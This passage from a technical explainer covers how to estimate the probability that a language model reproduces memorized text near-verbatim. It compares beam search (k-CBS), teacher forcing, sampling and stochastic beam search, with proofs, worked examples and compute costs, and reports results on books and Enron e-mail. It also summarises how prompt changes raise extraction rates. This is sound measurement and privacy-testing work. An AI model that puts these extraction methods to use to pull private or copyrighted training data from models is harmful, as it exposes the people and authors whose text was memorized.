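| `length_penalty` | Divides the log-probability by a power of the length | The score is no longer a log-probability |
| `early_stopping` | If true, ends the search once B candidates are complete | The search can end before 50 tokens |
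| `suppress_tokens` | Bans chosen tokens | Banning end-of-text and then rescaling makes other probabilities too high |

Hugging Face strongly recommends turning on rescaling because its search algorithms assume normalized scores. The length penalty is easier to overlook. A 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.001 has a log-probability of −6.91. If the library divides this by 50, the score becomes −0.138, and a tester who exponentiates it without first multiplying by 50 gets a probability of 0.87. When all continuations are equally long, the penalty doesn't change their order, so a tester can't detect the mistake from the ranking.

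Cooper and colleagues point out that turning on top-k decoding in the library's beam search produces a random search that uses top-k sampling, not k-CBS. They found it easy to add the rescaled scores to the library, but they had to write their own search to handle end-of-text tokens correctly and skip the last cut.

A tester who has only the library's output can still get a valid bound. They can remove duplicates and continuations of the wrong length, run the rest through the model with teacher forcing, and apply top-k decoding to the scores. This gives the correct probabilities, although B continuations will usually recover less of the mass than B·k would.

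### Proof of the lower bound

Let R be the set of continuations that the search returns, and N the set of all 50-token continuations within the edit tolerance. The bound is the total probability of the continuations that belong to both sets:

LB = Σ P(v | prefix), summed over every v in both R and N

The proof that LB cannot exceed the near-verbatim mass rests on three facts.

Beam search never returns the same continuation twice, so the sum counts each returned continuation once. The search starts from a single path, and at each step all paths have the same length. Two new paths that extend different old paths differ wherever the old paths differ, and two that extend the same old path differ in their last token.

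Beam search computes the exact probability of each continuation it finds. It multiplies the rescaled probabilities of the tokens, and this product is by definition the probability of the continuation under top-k decoding.

The near-verbatim mass is the sum of P(v | prefix) over all matches v in N. Beam search returns a subset of these matches. Because no probability is negative, the sum over this subset is a lower bound on the near-verbatim mass.

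The bound is valid however the search chose its paths. A poor search gives a low bound, possibly zero, but never one above the true mass. The tester can also add matches from other sources if their probabilities are exact and they are not already on the list. For example, if the search missed the exact suffix, the tester can compute its probability by teacher forcing and add it to the bound.

Two token sequences sometimes produce the same text, because a tokenizer can split some words in more than one way. Both belong in the sum if they are within the tolerance, since a random draw could produce either.

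### The upper bound and early stopping

Assuming that every continuation the search loses is a match gives an upper bound on the near-verbatim mass. The rescaled probabilities sum to one at every step, so all the full-length continuations of a path together have that path's probability. When the search discards AT in the three-step example, it loses a total probability of 0.14, made up of ATT (0.126) and ATA (0.014).

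Every possible output is therefore either among the returned continuations or begins with exactly one path that the search discarded or removed. The covered mass and the probabilities of the lost paths sum to 1, so the lost paths have a total probability of 1 minus the covered mass. The near-verbatim mass can exceed the lower bound by at most this amount:

UB = LB + (1 − covered mass)

In the example, the upper bound is 0.776 + 0.20 = 0.976, while the true mass is 0.902. The bound is higher because it counts all four lost continuations as matches, although only ATT is a match.

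The upper bound also equals 1 minus the total probability of the returned continuations that do not match the target. In the example, the only such continuation is TAA, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.024 = 0.976. The upper bound can therefore fall only when the search finds continuations that do not match. To prove that a passage is below the extraction threshold of 0.001, these continuations would need to account for more than 99.9% of the probability. With ordinary text, a model usually spreads its probability over far too many continuations for 800 of them to reach that total.

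Cooper and colleagues say the upper bound is almost always very loose and use the lower bound as their estimate. A lower bound of at least 0.001 shows that a passage is extractable, but a smaller one usually doesn't show whether it is.

The search can stop early if its lower bound cannot reach the threshold. A path never becomes more likely as it grows, so 800 final continuations cannot total 0.001 if the best current path is below 0.001/800, or 0.00000125. A path whose tokens have an average (geometric-mean) probability of 25% falls below this level after ten tokens. k-CBS has an optional rule that stops the search and returns nothing once the best path falls below this level.

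The search could also safely use a stricter test and stop as soon as the 20 kept paths total less than 0.001, since their extensions cannot have more probability than the paths themselves. With either rule, stopping means only that this search cannot show that the passage is extractable. Matches it discarded earlier could still bring the true mass above the threshold.

### The "careless people" passage

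The passage of *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces in more than a third of attempts is the novel's well-known description of Tom and Daisy as "careless people". Cooper and colleagues used a prefix of 25 tokens, ending with "and then retreated", and a target suffix of 32 tokens, beginning with "back into their money". These are shorter than the usual 50 and 50. They ran k-CBS with B = 20 and *k* = 40, and the ten most likely continuations were all close to the book:

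| Rank | Probability | Levenshtein distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1477 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1431 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0671 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.0535 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0409 | 3 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.0385 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0286 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0214 | 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0.0186 | 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.0119 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the greedy continuation, which misses the target by one token, and the second is the exact suffix. All ten continuations have essentially the same words, with small differences in punctuation.

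Among all 800 continuations, those within a Levenshtein distance of 5 have a total probability of 0.7155. The model therefore reproduces this sentence nearly word for word in at least seven out of ten attempts, five times as often as it reproduces it verbatim. Allowing only one edit gives a lower bound of 0.4681, more than three times the verbatim probability.

The choice of distance has a large effect here. Four of the ten continuations are two or three edits from the target but have a Hamming distance of 22, because a small change has shifted the tokens that follow it. With a Hamming tolerance of 5, these four would not count, and the bound would fall by at least 0.148.

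Skipping the last cut also raises the bound in this example. The ten continuations in the table have a total probability of 0.5713. The next ten can have at most 0.0119 each, so the best 20 together cannot exceed 0.6903. The rest of the bound, at least 0.025, must come from continuations that an ordinary beam search would have discarded at the end.

### Why memorized text tends to survive

A lower bound is useful only if the search keeps most of the probability mass of the matching continuations. This is likely for memorized text, because a long continuation can have substantial probability only if the model assigns high probability to nearly every token.

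The extraction threshold of 0.001, which requires a geometric mean of 0.87 per token, also limits the number of unlikely tokens. If *c* of the tokens have a probability of α or less, and the others have at most 1, the probability of the whole continuation is at most αᶜ. For this to reach 0.001,

c ≤ ln(0.001) / ln(α)

With α = 0.5, the right-hand side is 9.97, so at most nine of the 50 tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less. With α = 0.1, the limit is three. These limits are extreme cases, since a continuation with nine tokens at 0.5 reaches the threshold only if the other 41 have a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.98.

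The same argument limits how low the tokens can be in the model's ranking. The token ranked R has a probability of at most 1/R, because the R − 1 tokens above it are at least as likely and the total cannot exceed 1. (One sentence in the paper's main text reverses this relation, but the proof in its appendix is correct.) Any token other than the model's first choice therefore has a probability of at most 0.5, and a continuation at the threshold can contain at most nine such tokens. At least 41 of its 50 tokens must then be the model's first choice. At most two can be outside the top ten, and at most one can be ranked 40th.

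Such a path is hard to push out of the beam. If each of its tokens has a probability of 0.87, the alternatives at any step share the remaining 0.13, so a branch that starts there has at most 0.13/0.87, or about 15%, of the path's probability. Even if every later token in the branch had a probability of 1, the branch would need 14 more tokens to become more probable than the path.

This does not guarantee that the original path stays in the beam. In the worst case, one rival path branches off at every step, and the model then continues it with probability 1. By the 34th token, 20 rivals would be ahead, and a beam of width 20 would discard the original path. But when a model continues with near certainty after a small departure, it has often returned to the memorized text, so the rivals are near matches themselves. Losing one path may then reduce the measured near-verbatim mass only slightly,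 because the search still recovers the probability of the others.

The limits apply to single continuations, but a passage can also reach the threshold of 0.001 through the sum of several, such as ten near matches with a probability of 0.0001 each. Each of these matches has a geometric mean token probability of 0.83 and can contain up to 13 tokens with a probability of 0.5 or less, so beam search is somewhat more likely to drop it.

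### A guarantee for the most likely continuations

Some paths are certain to survive. If a path's probability is above 1/(B + 1) at every step, the search cannot discard it.

The search would discard such a path only if it kept B other paths that were at least as likely. All B + 1 paths would then have probabilities above 1/(B + 1), so their total would exceed 1. But paths of equal length are mutually exclusive outcomes of the same random process, so their probabilities cannot total more than 1. The search must therefore keep the path at this step, and the same argument applies at every later step.

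A path's probability never rises as tokens are added, so it is enough to check the finished continuation. With B = 20, the search is guaranteed to return every continuation with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the *Gatsby* example, this guarantee covers the first four rows of the table, which total 0.4114. The search also found the other 0.3041 of the bound, but it was not guaranteed to.

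The guarantee also covers the suffixes that Hayes and colleagues reported greedy decoding missed. The Pythia 12B suffix from which greedy decoding diverged at the 37th token has a probability of 16.2%, so a beam width of 6 would be enough to guarantee that beam search returns it. A width of 20 guarantees the return of the suffixes about the Polish village and the handball player, which have probabilities of 9.74% and 9.09%.

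A path whose probability is below the limit can still survive. In the three-step example, the limit is 1/3, but the search keeps TA, which has a probability of 0.24. No lower limit would work for every model, because if B + 1 paths each have a probability of exactly 1/(B + 1), the search has to discard one of them. To guarantee that the search returns every continuation with a probability of 0.001, the beam width would need to be 1,000.

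The guarantee covers only individual continuations with probability above 1/(B + 1), so it may not apply to any part of a passage's near-verbatim mass. For example, a mass of 0.9 divided equally among 100 near matches gives each one a probability of 0.009, well below that limit. Cooper and colleagues note that no single continuation exceeds the limit for most extractable passages, so experiments are needed to determine whether the search works on them.

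### Survival in practice

Teacher forcing provides a partial check on the search, because it shows which exact suffixes the search should have found. Cooper and colleagues tested 6,152 overlapping passages of *Winnie-the-Pooh* on three Llama 2 models and counted those with a verbatim probability of at least 0.001. k-CBS found most of them. For the 70-billion-parameter model, teacher forcing found 668 passages and k-CBS found 624, or 93% as many. Teacher forcing found 48 and k-CBS 47 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 24 and 23 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

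In runs that also excluded paths too far from the target, doubling the beam width from 20 to 40 made little difference. At a tolerance of five edits, the number of extractable passages rose from 962 to 988 for the largest model and by at most three for the smaller models. The average near-verbatim mass of the extractable passages changed by less than 5%. These results support the choice of B = 20 for this book, but they do not show how much probability both widths missed.

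When Cooper and colleagues restricted the beam search to exact matches, it found 668 passages for the largest model. Teacher forcing found the same number, but the two sets differed slightly. The two calculations round numbers differently because the search generates one token at a time and reuses stored intermediate results. This rounding error can move a passage across the threshold if it is very close, so the lower bound is exact only up to rounding error.

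## Passages that beam search misses, and how samples can recover them

A lower bound of zero means that the search returned no continuation that matches the target suffix. The model may still produce a match, because the search discards most paths. Two constructed passages show how this happens with a beam width of 20 and *k* = 40. In both, the model reproduces the passage nearly verbatim in one attempt out of a hundred, which is ten times the extraction threshold.

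### An unlikely first token

Suppose the prefix ends where many different texts could follow, such as after a chapter heading or a greeting. The first token of the target suffix has probability 0.01 and ranks 30th among the 40 permitted tokens. After that token, every remaining target token has probability 1. The other 39 first tokens lead to unrelated text.

The verbatim probability is 0.01 × 1⁴⁹ = 0.01. After the first step, beam search has 40 paths and keeps the 20 most likely, so it drops the target. None of the continuations it returns matches the target, so the bound is zero. Teacher forcing follows the target regardless of its rank, so one pass gives the correct probability. Random sampling needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

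It matters that the other first tokens lead to unrelated text. If they led back to the passage, each continuation would be only one substitution from the target, and the search would return many of them as near matches.

### Mass spread over 100,000 variants

Now suppose the passage is a form letter that ends with a five-digit reference number, with one token per digit. The model has memorized the letter but not the number, so all ten digits are equally likely at each of the last five positions. The 45 tokens before the number have a combined probability of 0.01, or about 0.90 each.

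There are 100,000 possible numbers, and all of them match with a tolerance of five edits, because at most five tokens differ. Their total probability is 0.01, but each continuation has a probability of only 10⁻⁷. The search returns 800 continuations, 40 from each of 20 paths. Only ten of the 40 possible last tokens are digits, so at most 200 continuations can match. Their total probability is at most 0.00002, less than a tenth of the threshold.

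Teacher forcing does not help, since the exact suffix has a probability of 10⁻⁷, like all the others. Sampling still needs only 299 draws, because its hit rate depends on the continuations' total probability and not on how many of them share it.

| | Unlikely first token | Five free digits |
|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim mass | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Verbatim probability | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| Beam search's lower bound | 0 | at most 0.00002 |
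| Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | 299 | 299 |

The gap can be much larger. If the model gave each of the 45 tokens before the number a probability of 1, it would reproduce the letter nearly verbatim in every attempt. Each continuation would then have a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the bound could not exceed 0.002.

### What the token-rank argument leaves out

The previous section showed that a continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain very few low-ranked tokens. The suffix with the unlikely first token is within this limit, since the model ranks 49 of its 50 tokens first. But the limit only applies to the number of low-ranked tokens, and a single one can be enough for beam search to discard a path.

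With a beam width of 20, the search drops any path that takes a token ranked 21st or lower before the last step. At least 20 other tokens extend the same path with probabilities at least as high, and those extensions are enough to fill the beam, no matter how likely the path was before that token or how certain the model would be after it. The only exception is a token ranked 21st when the end-of-text token ranks above it, because the search removes finished paths before it chooses which 20 to keep. A continuation at the extraction threshold can contain up to two tokens ranked 21st or lower, since (1/21)² is about 0.0023. The rank limit therefore permits continuations that the search can never return.

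The probability that can be lost this way is limited for any one continuation. A token ranked 21st has a probability of at most 1/21, so a continuation that contains it has a probability of at most 4.8%. This agrees with the survival guarantee, which covers every continuation with a higher probability.

The argument assumes a single continuation with a probability of at least 0.001, so it doesn't apply to the form letter, which has none. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻⁷ can contain up to seven tokens that each have a probability of 0.1 or less, which leaves room for the five digits.

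### How many known suffixes the search loses

Real passages are rarely as extreme as these two, and teacher forcing shows how often the search loses an exact suffix in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 passages of Enron e-mail, using the usual threshold of 0.001:

| Model | Extraction rate by teacher forcing | Extraction rate by beam search, exact suffix only | Passages the search missed |
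|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.92% | 1.54% | 38 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.53% | 3.21% | 32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.16% | 4.83% | 35 |
| Pythia 12B | 6.52% | 6.10% | 44 |

The search missed 20% of the extractable suffixes for the smallest model and 7% for the largest. Cooper and colleagues attribute the difference to the low probability of the missed suffixes. Larger models tend to give extractable passages higher probabilities, so a smaller share of them is close to the threshold. In *The Great Gatsby*, a version of the search that also excludes paths too far from the target missed 86 of about 2,800 suffixes for Llama 2 70B.

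Some of these misses come from rounding differences between the two calculations. Others occur because the beam has limited places and the search gives them to the most likely paths, whether or not they resemble the target. The search can miss the exact suffix and still find the passage, since the near matches it returns may reach the threshold without it.

The comparison covers only exact suffixes, because listing the near matches that the search should have returned would take more computation. The share of near-verbatim mass that the search loses could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

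### Wider beams and better use of the beam

Widening the beam recovered only a few more suffixes in the *Winnie-the-Pooh* runs described in the previous section. For the largest of the three Llama 2 models, the number of exact suffixes found rose from 658 at a width of 20 to 664 at 30 and 665 at 40, out of the 668 that teacher forcing found. Doubling the width nearly doubled the running time.

The small change in the average near-verbatim mass is a poor measure of how much probability the wider beam recovered, because each average covers only the passages that count as extractable at that width. A wider beam can lower the average by adding weakly memorized passages, even if the bound for every other passage rises.

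Excluding distant paths while keeping 20 places in the beam helped more than doubling the number of places did. At each step, this version of the search checks whether any completion of a path could still come within the tolerance. For the Hamming distance, it counts the mismatches so far and drops a path once they exceed the tolerance. For the Levenshtein distance, it compares the path with openings of several lengths from the target suffix, because a later insertion or deletion can realign the two texts. It drops the path only if all of these distances exceed the tolerance.

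With a width of 20 and a tolerance of five edits, this version found 962 extractable passages for the largest model, compared with 895 for the ordinary search. Widening the beam to 40 added 26 more. In every setting that Cooper and colleagues tried, the version that excludes distant paths found at least as many passages as the ordinary search, although it does not always find the same ones.

Neither widening the beam nor excluding distant paths fixes both constructed failures. A width of 30 would keep the unlikely first token after the first step, and a width of 100 would guarantee that it survives to the end. Excluding distant paths would not save it at a tolerance of five edits, because a path with one token is at most one edit from the target, so all 40 paths remain eligible. At a tolerance of zero, only the target would remain, but teacher forcing gives the same result with less work.

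For the form letter, reaching the threshold of 0.001 takes 10,000 matches. At ten matches per path, the beam width must be at least 1,000, and larger if unrelated text occupies part of the beam.

### Misses that both methods share

Beam search and random sampling both estimate the probability of a match after one prefix. If a model reproduces a passage only after some other prompt, the near-verbatim mass for the tester's prefix can be zero. Both methods would then correctly report zero, although the passage is extractable. The result can also change greatly when the prefix changes by one token. In the example with the unlikely first token, moving that token from the suffix to the prefix raises the probability of the remaining 49 tokens from 0.01 to 1.

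More, Ganesh and Farnadi measured this dependence on the prompt in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2025). They sampled 100,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models and, for each one, tried to extract the same 50 tokens with prompts of different lengths. All the prompts for a sequence ended at the same point, so a shorter prompt was the last part of a longer one. Most of the experiments used Pythia 6.9B and counted only exact matches.

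Longer prompts extracted more text overall, up to the maximum of 500 tokens. But when More and colleagues counted every passage extracted with at least one prompt length, the rate was noticeably higher than with 500 tokens alone, so some passages appeared only when the model was given less of the preceding text. Deleting or masking random tokens in the prompt, or adding random characters at the start, sharply reduced the extraction rate. Yet these damaged prompts extracted some passages that the intact prompt did not.

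Small changes to the prompt increased the total amount of data extracted by over 20%. The study's headline result, a doubling of the extraction risk, also combines models of different sizes and versions saved at different points in training, so prompt changes alone do not explain it. The experiments record only whether each prompt succeeded, so they do not show whether changing the prompt raised a passage's probability from zero to a high value or only slightly, from just below the threshold for success to just above it.

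More and colleagues report that other researchers have failed to elicit text that a model has not memorised, even with prompts optimised for the purpose. They offer this in reply to the objection that any text might become extractable if a tester tried enough prompts. A tester can check whether that is happening by running the same prompts on text that the model never saw.

With several prompts, the near-verbatim masses p₁, p₂, … can be combined. If a user makes one attempt with each prompt, the chance of at least one match is

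1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

This expression increases with each p, so replacing each mass with its lower bound from beam search gives a lower bound on the combined chance.

Both methods can also miss memorized text because of the rule for what counts as a match. Cooper and colleagues inspected likely continuations of *Winnie-the-Pooh* passages that were more than five edits from the target. Most were clearly memorized but had different punctuation or line breaks, and a few reproduced another part of the book. They then scored the same output with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation, and accepted scores of 0.75 or more. For the largest model, this added 123 extractable passages and removed six, raising the total from 895 to 1,012. Random sampling with a tolerance of five edits would have rejected the same continuations.

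### Adding samples to the beam's bound

For a single prefix and a fixed matching rule, the tester can combine all three calculations. Teacher forcing comes first because it gives the exact verbatim probability, which is a lower bound on the probability of a match. Cooper and colleagues suggest running teacher forcing alongside beam search and counting any passage that either method finds, though they warn that rounding differences may affect the result.

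Samples can then estimate whatever is still missing. The following method is a mathematical derivation from the definitions of the two estimates, not the result of an experiment:

1. Run beam search and add the exact suffix to its output if the search missed it. Let L be the total probability of the matches on this list.
2. Draw M random continuations under the same decoding scheme.
3. Count the continuations that match the target suffix but are not on the list. Call this number h.
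4. Report L + h/M.

If p is the near-verbatim mass, the matches not on the list have total probability q = p − L. Each draw produces one of them with probability q, so h/M has expected value q. The whole estimate then has expected value L + q = p, so it is unbiased. The tester has to compare token sequences in step 3, because a different tokenization of the same text is a separate continuation with its own probability.

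L is a fixed number and adds no variance. The variance of the estimate is therefore the variance of h/M:

q(1 − q)/M

Plain sampling has a variance of p(1 − p)/M. To bring the standard error down to a fraction η of the near-verbatim mass, the combined method needs

M ≥ q(1 − q)/(η²p²)

Suppose the true mass is 0.01 and the bound is 0.009, which leaves 0.001 to estimate. For a relative error of 10%, the formula gives 0.001 × 0.999/(0.1² × 0.01²) = 999 draws, while plain sampling needs 9,900. The saving depends on how much of the mass the list already contains:

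| Bound L, for a true mass of 0.01 | Missing mass | Draws for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 4,975 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 100 |

For small masses, the number of draws needed is roughly proportional to the share of the mass that the search missed. If the search finds almost nothing, as with the form letter, the method needs about as many draws as plain sampling, and the estimate is still correct on average.

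The two results differ in how informative they are, even though their standard errors are equal. In the example with 999 draws, the tester expects only one new match and will see none 37% of the time. One new match gives an estimate of about 0.0100. The exact binomial interval for the missing mass, with L added to both ends, then runs from 0.0090 to 0.0146. Plain sampling with 99 hits in 9,900 draws gives an interval from about 0.0081 to 0.0122. The combined method's interval has a higher lower end, because L is a certain lower bound, but it also has a higher upper end.

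Samples also give a tighter upper bound than the very loose one from beam search. If none of the M draws is a new match, the 95% upper limit on the near-verbatim mass is about L + 3/M. If L is 0.0005, the tester needs about 6,000 draws with no new match to show that the mass is at most 0.001, because 3/M can be at most 0.0005.

### When most of the mass is already known

For strongly memorized passages, the combined method can have higher variance than plain sampling. If the true mass p is 0.95 and the bound L is 0.45, the missing mass is 0.5. The variance for one draw is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for plain sampling. This happens whenever L is below 2p − 1, which is possible only when p is above one half.

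The tester can avoid the problem by drawing only continuations that the search did not return. Every such continuation begins with exactly one path that the search discarded or removed. The tester can store those paths, choose one with a chance proportional to its probability, and let the model complete it at random. (A path that has already ended counts as a miss.) If C is the covered mass and h of the M draws match, the estimate is

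L + (1 − C) × h/M

Here L includes only matches that the beam search returned. The variance is q(1 − C − q)/M, which is never greater than that of plain sampling, because q is at most p and C is at least L. In the example, if every returned continuation is a match, C is also 0.45, and the variance for one draw is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, about half that of plain sampling.

This version helps most when the search has covered much of the total probability, including continuations that do not match. If it has covered little, as with most text that the model has not memorized, nearly every ordinary sample already falls outside the list, so storing the discarded paths saves little.

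### Stochastic beam search

*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) introduced a different approach, stochastic beam search, which builds randomness into the search itself. A single run draws B different continuations at random without replacement, meaning that each draw excludes the continuations already drawn and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Plain sampling often draws the same likely continuation many times, and the repeats add little information.

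The method relies on the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values. If a program adds an independent random number from this distribution to the log-probability of each possible continuation, the continuation with the highest score is an ordinary random draw from the model. The continuations with the B highest scores are B draws without replacement.

Scoring every continuation is impossible, so stochastic beam search finds the highest scores without listing them all. It gives each partial path the score of its best possible completion, which it can draw at random without knowing what that completion is:

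1. Give the prefix a random score from the Gumbel distribution.
2. For each path in the beam, compute the log-probability of every permitted extension and add fresh random noise to each.
3. Adjust the scores of these extensions so that the highest equals the score of the path they extend.
4. Keep the B extensions with the highest scores and repeat from step 2 until the continuations are complete.

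Step 3 keeps the random choices consistent: if an unlikely first token receives a high score, one of its extensions receives the same score. Otherwise, an unlikely path would need another high random draw at every step, and the search would return unlikely continuations far less often than the model produces them.

The cut in step 4 never loses the B continuations with the highest scores. At any step, at most B paths lead to them, and those paths score higher than all the others. Ordinary beam search lacks this guarantee, because a path's probability does not show how that probability will be divided among its completions.

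To estimate the near-verbatim mass, the tester sets aside the returned continuation with the lowest score and uses that score as a cut-off. Let *t* be *e* raised to the power of this score. Each remaining continuation v that matches then contributes

P(v) / (1 − e^(−P(v)/t))

The denominator is the probability that the continuation's score exceeds the cut-off. Kool and colleagues prove that the sum of these contributions is unbiased, even though the cut-off is random.

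The formula treats likely continuations much as beam search does and unlikely ones much as plain sampling does. Suppose *t* is 0.05. A continuation with a probability of 0.3 is almost certain to be in the sample and contributes 0.3007, close to the 0.3 it would add to a beam-search bound. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻⁷ is very unlikely to be in the sample, but if it is, it contributes about 0.05, the same as one hit in 20 plain draws.

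When the model spreads its probability over many texts, *t* is close to 1/B. For the suffix with the unlikely first token, a run with B = 20 would then include the target about 18% of the time and contribute 0.055 to the estimate when it did. The estimate is correct on average but hardly better than one from 20 ordinary draws. Stochastic beam search has an advantage when a few continuations hold much of the probability, as often happens with memorized text. Each of those continuations takes only one place in nearly every run, and the remaining places go to less likely continuations.

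The plain sum of the matching probabilities in each run is a guaranteed lower bound on the true value, as with ordinary beam search. The weighted sum has no such guarantee and can be well above the true value in a single run.

Kool and colleagues found that the unbiased estimate had high variance, so they preferred to divide it by the total weight of all the continuations in the sample, matching or not. This introduces a bias that disappears as the sample approaches the full set of possible continuations. They tested both versions on a translation model by estimating the average quality score of its translations for three sentences. Over 100 repetitions with samples of up to 250 translations, the divided estimate varied much less than plain sampling at temperatures below 0.5, with no visible bias. At 0.5, the two were similar.

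Low temperatures concentrate probability on a few outputs, so these results support using the method when the distribution is already concentrated. They do not establish a gain for extraction, where the temperature is usually 1 and any gain would depend on the passage. No extraction study appears to have used stochastic beam search. A tester who tried it would need to rescale the top-*k* probabilities at every step, as in k-CBS, because the method requires the probabilities of all of a path's extensions to add up to the path's own probability. The denominator also needs a numerically stable formula for very unlikely continuations, since subtracting two nearly equal numbers can erase most of the significant digits.

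## Computation needed and accuracy at equal cost

Beam search with a width of 20 takes as much computation as drawing 20 random continuations. Near the extraction threshold, 20 draws almost never include a match, so beam search is usually the better use of that computation. Sampling can do better on strongly memorized passages, and it is the only option when a model returns nothing but text.

### Counting token evaluations

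In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues measure cost in token evaluations. One token evaluation is the work of passing one token through the model. The model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache), so each new step processes only the newest token. With a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, the costs are as follows:

- Greedy decoding processes the 50 prefix tokens, which gives the scores for the first new token. It then processes each new token to get the scores for the next. The 50th new token needs no processing because nothing follows it, so the total is 50 + 49 = 99.
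- Teacher forcing processes all 100 tokens of the passage in one pass.
- Sampling processes the prefix once and then 49 tokens for each of M draws, a total of 50 + 49M.
- k-CBS processes the prefix once and then the last token of each of its B paths in 49 rounds, a total of 50 + 49B.

| Method | Token evaluations | Multiple of greedy cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 | 1 | One continuation |
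| Teacher forcing | 100 | 1 | Exact verbatim probability |
| k-CBS, B = 20 | 1,030 | 10 | Up to 800 continuations with their probabilities |
| Sampling, 20 draws | 1,030 | 10 | 20 random continuations |
| Sampling, 3,000 draws | 147,050 | 1,500 | 95% chance of a hit at a mass of 0.001 |
| Sampling, 100,000 draws | 4,900,050 | 49,500 | Relative error of 10% at a mass of 0.001 |

At the extraction threshold, detecting a match by sampling takes about 140 times as much computation as beam search, and measuring the mass takes about 4,800 times as much. Cooper and colleagues tested 13,390 overlapping passages of *The Great Gatsby*. Beam search on all of them takes at most 13.8 million token evaluations, fewer than drawing 100,000 samples for each of three passages.

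The table's token counts for sampling are minimums, reached only if all draws share one processed copy of the prefix. Standard generation software often processes the prefix again, which brings each draw closer to 99 token evaluations and roughly doubles the total. However, among extractable passages, those at the threshold take the most computation. At a mass of 0.1, a relative error of 10% takes 900 draws, or 44,150 token evaluations.

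Teacher forcing takes the same amount of computation whatever the probability. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use thresholds as low as 10⁻²⁷ for books tested on Llama 3.1 70B. One pass over 100 tokens can measure such a probability, while sampling would need about 3 × 10²⁷ draws for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

An exact calculation is also practical at a tolerance of one edit. With *k* = 40, each target token has at most 39 permitted alternatives. For each alternative, the tester can reuse the cache up to that position and process only the remaining tokens. This takes at most 39 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 47,775 token evaluations in addition to teacher forcing, about a third as many as 3,000 draws require. For up to two substitutions, the same calculation takes about 30 million token evaluations, six times as many as 100,000 draws require.

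### Ten or twenty times the cost of greedy decoding

The study of near-verbatim extraction says in one place that k-CBS takes about 10 times as much computation as greedy decoding, and in another that it takes about 20 times as much. The ratio is 1,030 to 99, or 10.4, when the prefix is counted, and 980 to 49, or exactly 20, when it is not.

k-CBS and greedy decoding each process the prefix once, so a longer prefix lowers the ratio of their token evaluations. With a 500-token prefix, k-CBS takes 1,480 evaluations and greedy decoding takes 549, a ratio of 2.7. The paper's rule of thumb that the ratio is half the beam width holds only when the prefix and suffix are about equally long. That higher ratio can still be the better guide to running time, because the model processes the prefix tokens in parallel but generates the suffix one step at a time.

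### Twenty draws against a beam of 20

With 1,030 token evaluations, the tester can either take 20 draws or run a beam search of width 20. The error of sampling varies between runs, while the relative error of beam search is the share of the probability mass that it fails to recover. If the search recovers 80% of the mass, for example, its relative error is 20% every time. The last column of this table gives the share that beam search must recover to match the typical error of 20 draws.

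| Near-verbatim mass | Chance of at least one hit | Relative error of 20 draws | Share the beam must recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 707% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 222% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 7% | 93% |

The zeros in the first two rows mean only that 20 draws give a very poor estimate. A method that reported a mass of zero for every passage would be useless, yet its relative error would be 100%, lower than the 222% for 20 draws. For small masses, it matters more whether the method finds a match at all. Beam search always returns any continuation with a probability above 1/21, whereas 20 draws include a continuation with probability 1/21 only 62% of the time.

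Sampling is competitive with beam search when the mass is large. If beam search recovers 90% of the mass, an estimate from 20 draws is more accurate once the mass exceeds about 0.83. Detection by sampling can also require less computation, because the tester can stop at the first hit. At a mass of 0.5, the first hit takes two draws on average, or 148 token evaluations.

Comparing 800 continuations with 20 overstates how thorough beam search is, because the 800 consist of 20 different 49-token openings, each with 40 possible last tokens. A tester with access to the model's scores can improve sampling in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of all the last tokens that would give a match instead of drawing the last token at random. This requires no extra token evaluations and keeps the estimate unbiased.

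Sampling also works better when the probability is spread over many continuations. For the form letter with five unpredictable digits, 20 draws have an 18% chance of a hit, while a beam of 20 can never show that the letter is extractable.

The same amount of computation can give a good estimate of the average mass of a corpus. Suppose a tester makes 20 draws for each of 10,000 passages, and the average near-verbatim mass is 0.005. The 200,000 draws estimate this average with a relative error of about 3% at most, even though the estimates for individual passages are very rough. Averaging the beam-search bounds takes as much computation but gives a result that is too low by an unknown amount.

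### The direct test on one passage

Cooper and colleagues compared the two methods on the *Gatsby* passage they used to show how slowly sampling converges for Llama 2 7B. They drew 10,000 continuations in each of three runs with different random seeds. Beam search gave a lower bound of about 0.01, 89.4% of the average estimate from these runs. With 20 draws, which take the same amount of computation as the beam search, sampling produced no hits.

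The 89.4% figure is uncertain. At this mass, 30,000 draws contain a little over 300 hits, so the sampling estimate has a relative standard error of about 5%, and the search could have recovered anything from about 80% of the mass to all of it. If 89.4% is correct, sampling needs about 8,000 draws, or about 380 times the search's computation, to bring its typical error down to the 10.6% that the search missed.

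This comparison uses a single passage, and the appendix's list of all the paper's experiments includes no other that uses sampling. The result shows that beam search can come close to the true mass with a small fraction of the computation that sampling needs, but one passage is not enough to tell how often this happens. The share of the mass that beam search recovers could be quite different for other passages, models and kinds of text.

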